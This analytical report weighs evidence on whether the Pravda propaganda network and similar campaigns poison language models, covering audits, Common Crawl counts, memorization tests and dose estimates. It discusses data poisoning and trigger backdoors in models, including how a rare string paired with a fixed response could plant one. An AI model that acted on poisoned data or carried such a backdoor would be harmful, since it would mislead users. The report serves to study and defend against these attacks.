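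Each chatbot in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues gave 104 answers, but to only 13 different prompts. For three of the four chatbots, repeated answers to the same prompt differed on whether they supported the false claim in only 3% to 4% of cases, so 104 answers from one of these chatbots contain little more information than 13 would. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that their sample limits the study's statistical power.

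A large enough audit can show that two models differ, but not why. With 5,800 prompts, an auditor would also detect small differences unrelated to the campaign. The best comparison would be a model from the same developer with nearly the same training.

A small audit that finds nothing should barely change the estimated probability that a campaign worked. Suppose "worked" means a shift of 2.6 points and the auditor gives each model 100 prompts. The audit would find nothing about 93% of the time if the campaign had worked and 95% of the time if it had not. By Bayes' rule, a negative result would lower the probability only from 6% to 5.9%. With 5,800 prompts per model, the audit would miss the shift only 20% of the time, and a negative result would lower the probability to 1.3%.

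A shift of 2.6 points could still matter for a widely used chatbot. If a million people asked it to choose between the two claims, about 26,000 more would get the campaign's answer. If an audit with 100 prompts per model finds no shift, that is good evidence against a shift of 19 points but almost no evidence against one of 2.6.

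## What do the experiments imply for the campaigns that have been reported?

Pravda (Russian for "truth") is a network of automated websites that repost pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Researchers first knew it as Portal Kombat. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) linked it to an IT company in Crimea. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news article, identifies its founder as Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer who has been under EU sanctions since July 2025.

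The Pravda network writes almost nothing itself. NewsGuard found that it collects articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, an April 2025 analysis of a dataset built by the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 136,000 articles that cited the state news agency TASS and 54,000 that cited the state broadcaster RT. A model that has learned a claim found on Pravda may therefore have learned it from TASS. The network's own effect on a model is only the additional effect of its copies.

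### Where the 3.6 million articles come from

*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (American Sunlight Project, 2025) estimates that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. Most accounts give 3.6 million as the number it published in 2024, but the figure is a yearly rate estimated from a small sample taken in early 2025. The researchers picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in January or early February. The average was 213.4 articles per site, which they scaled up to 20,273 articles every two days, or more than 3.6 million a year.

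The Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, so a different draw of ten sites could have given a very different total. The researchers thought their estimate was too low because the sample had missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

NewsGuard then gave 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024, and news outlets repeated it. The CheckFirst dataset suggests that the real number was lower. It contained 3.7 million articles from the summer of 2023 to April 2025. At the rate the American Sunlight Project estimated, the network would have published about 1.1 million articles in the first three and a half months of 2025, leaving about 2.6 million for 2023 and 2024 together. The dataset omits some older sites aimed at Ukrainian cities, so this is only a rough check.

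The publication rate has also changed since. According to Centrum.cz, the German broadcaster NDR counted more than 800,000 articles on the German site over three years, or about 730 a day. In June 2026 the site averaged about 100 a day.

### Evidence of intent

The American Sunlight Project proposed that the network's operators wanted language models to absorb its articles. The project's main evidence was that the sites serve human readers badly. They have no search function, their pages scroll unreliably, and the one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

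These facts fit an attempt to influence models, but they also fit a cheap automated operation whose managers are paid by volume. The researchers suggested two other motives that could coexist with influencing models: saturating the web so that more people see the material, and making claims more believable by exposing people to them in several places. They did not test any language models, and wrote that the network was "not necessarily effective". They were less cautious in their American Sunlight Project press release, which referred to "the likelihood that their content is flooding the training data".

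Better evidence of intent has since appeared for a different operation. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US, UK and EU sanctions. Its plans included reference websites built for developers to scrape into training datasets. One operation aimed at Germany involved creating more than 200,000 web pages and had monthly quotas for influencing AI systems.

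The leaked plans are strong evidence that some propagandists are trying to change models, but poor evidence that they have succeeded, because a contractor has an interest in telling its client that the work is effective. Alyukov and colleagues similarly say that the people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate the campaigns' influence to justify their budgets.

### What the 33% measured

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by Pravda 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories, using three styles of prompt for each, which gave 450 answers. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of the answers repeated the false story, 48.2% debunked it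 and 18.2% were inconclusive.

The 33% comes from prompts about stories that NewsGuard already knew were false and present on Pravda sites, so it does not estimate how often chatbots repeat propaganda to ordinary users. ASP's report mentions an earlier NewsGuard audit (June 2024) in which ten chatbots reproduced Russian disinformation 31.8% of the time. The two audits used different prompts, so their results do not show a trend, but a rate of about a third was evidently not unique to Pravda's stories.

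Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which normally means pages found by live search. They also mentioned web crawlers, which collect pages for both search engines and training sets, and this may have contributed to later accounts confusing search with training. Meduza changed "retrieved data" to "training data". Bergmanis and colleagues cite the one-third figure as one reason for filtering the training data of TildeOpen, from which they removed Pravda's domains. An audit of chatbots with search does not show that training on those pages would have done harm, though removing the domains is sensible anyway.

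The dates also make training an unlikely explanation. In November 2024, Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site, according to DFRLab. The chatbots in NewsGuard's audit had finished training before March 2025, and most of their training text would have been older than that, so they could have learned very little from English Pravda pages in Common Crawl. The dates do not rule out training, because companies also run their own crawlers and the network had sites in other languages and at older addresses. But UNITED24 Media reported from the audit that seven of the ten chatbots cited specific Pravda articles, and live search alone explains those citations.

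An estimate of the number of people exposed has the same ambiguity. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give users in the European Union 500,000 or more Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. The researchers multiplied survey data on how many people get news from chatbots by Ukraine's share of Google searches, the number of answers per visit and the share of answers with Russian influence. An error in any of these inputs carries through to the total. Even if the total is right, it counts answers that users saw, and live search could account for all the Russian influence in them.

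### DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl

DFRLab looked directly for propaganda in training data by taking page addresses from the English Pravda site's directory and checking how many Common Crawl had archived. The number rose from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. The main English site had already published 257,800 articles by April 2025, so the crawler had captured less than a sixth of its output.

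To find out whether a model had trained on particular texts, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. They used the base model because post-training can hide what a model has memorized. The results varied:

| Text | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
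| Doppelgänger's Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Empty pages in the sample checked | Not reproduced |
| Press release for a Chinese state documentary, 2023 | Archived as readable text | Reproduced almost word for word |
| English Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, as most pages are too recent |

The RT result is strong evidence that Llama trained on the article, since a model is very unlikely to guess a long passage word for word. It is weaker evidence that the article changed what the model treats as true. A model can continue RT's article when a prompt opens with a sentence from it, and still give a different answer when someone asks whether the laboratories existed. DFRLab does not report asking the model any neutral questions about them.

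The RT and Doppelgänger results suggest that the number of archived pages is a poor guide to what a model memorizes. Seventeen captures of one RT article left a clear trace, while nearly 10,000 pages from a Doppelgänger site left none that the researchers could find. DFRLab attributes the RT result to the article's heavy indexing. Other sites also copy RT's articles, so Llama may have trained on many more than those 17 copies. Pravda posts the same article on dozens of its sites, which could have the same effect if the copies survived deduplication.

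In its introduction, DFRLab uses the 250-document result to infer propaganda's effect from its presence, then states that training data "has already been compromised". The audit supports that statement for RT and the Chinese press release, at least in the sense that propaganda was in one model's training data. For Pravda, the audit shows only that the pages were in the archive. The 250-document result can't supply the missing evidence, because it is about models producing gibberish after a trigger.

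The introduction also states that once harmful content is in a model's weights, the only fix is to retrain the model from scratch. The experiments suggest otherwise. Later clean training weakened the German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, and fine-tuning removed most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in their larger models. A developer who knows which claim to look for can also train the chatbot to respond to it correctly. DFRLab's own conclusion is more cautious about the odds of success, describing the effect of such campaigns as highly variable and often a matter of chance.

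### A second count that does not confirm the first

Brandizzi, who works on training data for language models, reports far larger numbers in *The Digital Poisoners*. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains he associated with the Pravda network and found nearly 2 million documents from 2024 alone. He also found 21,998 in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered dataset from the chip company Nvidia, and 6,920 in the low-quality part.

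Many of the documents in these counts cannot have come from the network's websites, so the counts are not the important independent check they would otherwise be. Brandizzi counted 3,783 documents from 2013 and 879,992 from 2020, but the American Sunlight Project dates the network's founding to early 2022. About a third of the documents were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak. The search most likely picked up unrelated newspapers, such as Ukrainska Pravda in Ukraine and the Slovak daily Pravda.

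Unrelated newspapers would also explain why the matching documents were about 15 times as common in Nemotron's high-quality part as in its low-quality part, which Brandizzi found alarming, because a quality filter should favour professional journalism. He classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda, based on their similarity to phrases such as "NATO aggression", which also appear in news reports about propaganda. He left out English for lack of computing power, so his figures cannot be compared with DFRLab's 40,000 pages.

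Pravda's material can also reach a corpus through Wikipedia, which a count of Pravda's domains would miss. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. If an editor has put a false claim from Pravda into the text of an article, blocking Pravda's domains will not remove it. The number of links does not show how often this has happened, because an editor may cite a Pravda page for something true.

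### The dose for one narrative

The experiments measured how much text it took to plant a particular claim, so the relevant quantity for a campaign is the amount of its text about one narrative that a model trains on:

dose = pages collected × share about the narrative × share kept by filters × tokens per page.

Only the first of these has been counted. The calculation below assumes that filters keep 14% of pages, the rough guess used earlier for a network's own sites, and that a page contains 400 tokens, or about 300 words. The 400-token figure allows for many short posts, since NDR found that 80% of the German site's sources were Telegram channels.

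The share about one narrative is harder to guess. Meduza reports that NewsGuard had found at least 207 false narratives on the network. If the articles were spread evenly over them, each narrative would get about 0.5% of the articles. The real share could be lower, because many articles are ordinary news, or higher for some narratives, because the network may concentrate on a few themes. When the American Sunlight Project looked at 100 articles published on the US site on one day in January 2025, 20 were about an air accident in Washington the day before. So a share of 20% is possible for a day, but it would be very high for a single false claim over a year.

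| Pages collected | Assumed share about the narrative | Pages kept | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (English, in Common Crawl) | 0.5% | 28 | 11,000 |
| 40,000 (English, in Common Crawl) | 5% | 280 | 112,000 |
| 40,000 (English, in Common Crawl) | 20% | 1,120 | 448,000 |
| 257,800 (everything on the main English site by April 2025) | 5% | 1,805 | 722,000 |
| 3.7 million (everything in all languages by April 2025) | 5% | 25,900 | 10.4 million |

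In the second row, the campaign gets 280 documents into the corpus, which is more than 250, but the doses measured for claims make its success much less certain than that comparison suggests. Zhang and colleagues used about 1 million tokens per claim, roughly nine times as many as the 280 documents contain, and Slocum and colleagues needed 1 to 5 million to change a finished chatbot. Graf and colleagues saw an effect at about 104,000 tokens, but it was a shift of 4 percentage points in a brand preference after fine-tuning, in a model with only 260 million parameters. They gave their largest model no less than 520,000 tokens, more than any dose in the table that starts from the archived English pages.

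A developer who crawled the network more thoroughly than Common Crawl could collect a dose within the tested range, as the last two rows show. But the text in the final row is spread over dozens of languages, and in the experiments planted claims carried over only partly from one language to another. Removing near-copies would lower the dose in every row, possibly by a great deal, because the network mainly duplicates text.

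### What other coverage does to the dose

Little in the rest of the training data competed with the brand preferences, but Pravda's main subject is the war in Ukraine, one of the most heavily reported events of the decade. The table shows how much this difference matters under the earlier frequency model, in which a claim's probability is its share of the relevant texts. It uses the 280 documents from the example above and invented numbers for the other texts.

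| Texts that contradict the claim | Other texts that support it | Probability without Pravda | Probability with 280 Pravda documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 16.7% | 18.6% |

The last row probably resembles Pravda's situation most closely, because the network reposts claims that other outlets have already published. In that case the model repeats the claim fairly often, but Pravda's documents add less than two percentage points to the rate. An investigator who saw the model repeat the claim and found 280 Pravda documents in its training data could easily credit the network with an effect that came mostly from TASS and RT.

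The frequency model is crude, and its predictions apply to language models before post-training. It also treats all 280 documents as separate texts, when many would be versions of the same article. But the first row differs so much from the others that the amount of contrary coverage probably matters more than any plausible correction to the number of Pravda pages.

DFRLab makes a related argument about the RT article. It argues that there was little non-Russian reporting on the supposed biolabs, so Russian articles could disproportionately influence a model. That is a good reason to test claims about biolabs first, ideally by asking a base model neutral questions.

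### The sceptical reading

In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov and colleagues argue that the fear of grooming is exaggerated. They ran the audit described earlier on 22 April 2025, using the ordinary web versions of the four chatbots. Five of their 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure details in Pravda articles.

Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers, the highest rate of the four chatbots, compared with 5% overall. Nearly all of the 34 answers that referred to Pravda sites came from Copilot, and just four of the 34 used those links to support a false claim. The other 30 did not, but only one of them identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the network's articles as one side of "conflicting reports".

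This 5% differs from NewsGuard's 33% partly because the methods differed. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its rules for classifying answers, used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunked claims, so the last complaint must be about how it classified individual answers, and outsiders cannot settle that without seeing the answers.

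The audit by Alyukov and colleagues provides more transparent evidence than NewsGuard's about what people saw in April 2025, but it does not show that Pravda had no effect on the models' weights. In the last row of the table above, the network raises the probability of a claim from 16.7% to 18.6%. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 6,300 independent prompts per model and a comparison model that had not trained on Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues had far fewer prompts and no such comparison model.

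The timing weakens the sceptical conclusion as much as it weakens NewsGuard's. If Common Crawl held only 37 English Pravda articles in November 2024, chatbots available the following April had little chance to learn from them. Finding no grooming in those chatbots is therefore weak evidence about models trained on crawls from late 2025, when the archive held a thousand times as many of these articles.

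A later and much larger audit still found Pravda to be a minor presence in search results. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), produced for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of those citations. Most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions.

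Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the difference between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages, because exposure did not rise before the election. They also found hostile sources most often on well-documented subjects, which data voids (a lack of other material) cannot explain. Data voids could explain the results for the obscure English prompts that Alyukov and colleagues used, but in Russian, state media may rank highly even when plenty of other material is available.

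Sometimes a developer's controls are responsible for a chatbot's answers, rather than search or poisoned training data. Centrum.cz describes a test by the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi, who put seven questions about Russian disinformation to six chatbots. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven answers in Russian. In one case it generated a true answer about the massacre in Bucha, then replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it. The model evidently had the correct information, and the developer's controls suppressed it.

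### Claims that nothing contradicts

The near-constant dose for triggers is most likely to carry over to narratives when the narrative is a false claim about an obscure subject. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested such claims in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It chose stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and that mainstream media had barely covered, including one that Russia had captured Volnoye, a village in Ukraine.

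Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their 128 answers. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of the answers that repeated one, compared with 28% for Claude. Mistral's eight answers to the question about Volnoye were also inconsistent, ranging from finding no evidence of a Russian capture to stating the capture as fact.

Live search explains these answers better than training does. The claim about Volnoye dated from July 2026, and Claude said it had found reports from Sputnik and TASS but no independent confirmation. The high rate shows how chatbots behave when a search returns mostly one side's version. A model trained on a corpus with the same imbalance may learn to give similar answers, but the rate doesn't measure that.

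GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's search. The sites then appeared in the search results for only one of 34 answers, down from 30, but about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before. Although the sample was too small to detect a modest change, this result suggests that other sites were carrying the same claims. A developer who blocks a network's domains from training data faces the same problem.

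The best example in DFRLab's audit of a model learning obscure text in training involves commercial announcements. Public relations firms linked to Glassbridge had distributed announcements containing companies' phone numbers and web addresses. Given a company's name, Llama 3.1 405B filled in these details correctly. The researchers used a base model without search, so the details must have come from its weights. Presumably little else on the web gave a different number for the same company.

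This shows that a large model can absorb obscure details from distributed press releases, a part of the data void argument that Alyukov and colleagues could not test. But a phone number is easier to learn than a political narrative because it has one correct form and appears in nearly the same words each time, like the response to a trigger. DFRLab also did not establish how many copies Llama had trained on, so the example does not show how many are needed.

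### Where the backdoor result applies directly

The 250-document result would apply most directly to someone who published hundreds of pages that paired a rare string of characters with a fixed response, because no ordinary text would contradict the pairing. The pages would still have to get through the filters, and the response would have to survive post-training.

A chatbot's strange response to a published string would not by itself prove that the model had acquired a backdoor in training, because a chatbot with search could look up the string, find the page and follow what it read there. To rule this out, an investigator would have to turn search off and compare the response with responses to similar strings that nobody had published.

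The gibberish experiment applies less directly to website owners who feed corrupted text to AI crawlers, even when their text looks similar. The study of three such tools described earlier found 564 of their documents in Common Crawl, more than twice the 250 used in the experiment. But a backdoor requires the documents to share a trigger, and website owners who only want to spoil training data have no reason to include one. Their text could still lower a model's general quality, but in the experiments by Halder and colleagues that effect depended on the poison's share of the training data, which is negligible for 564 documents in an archive of billions of pages.
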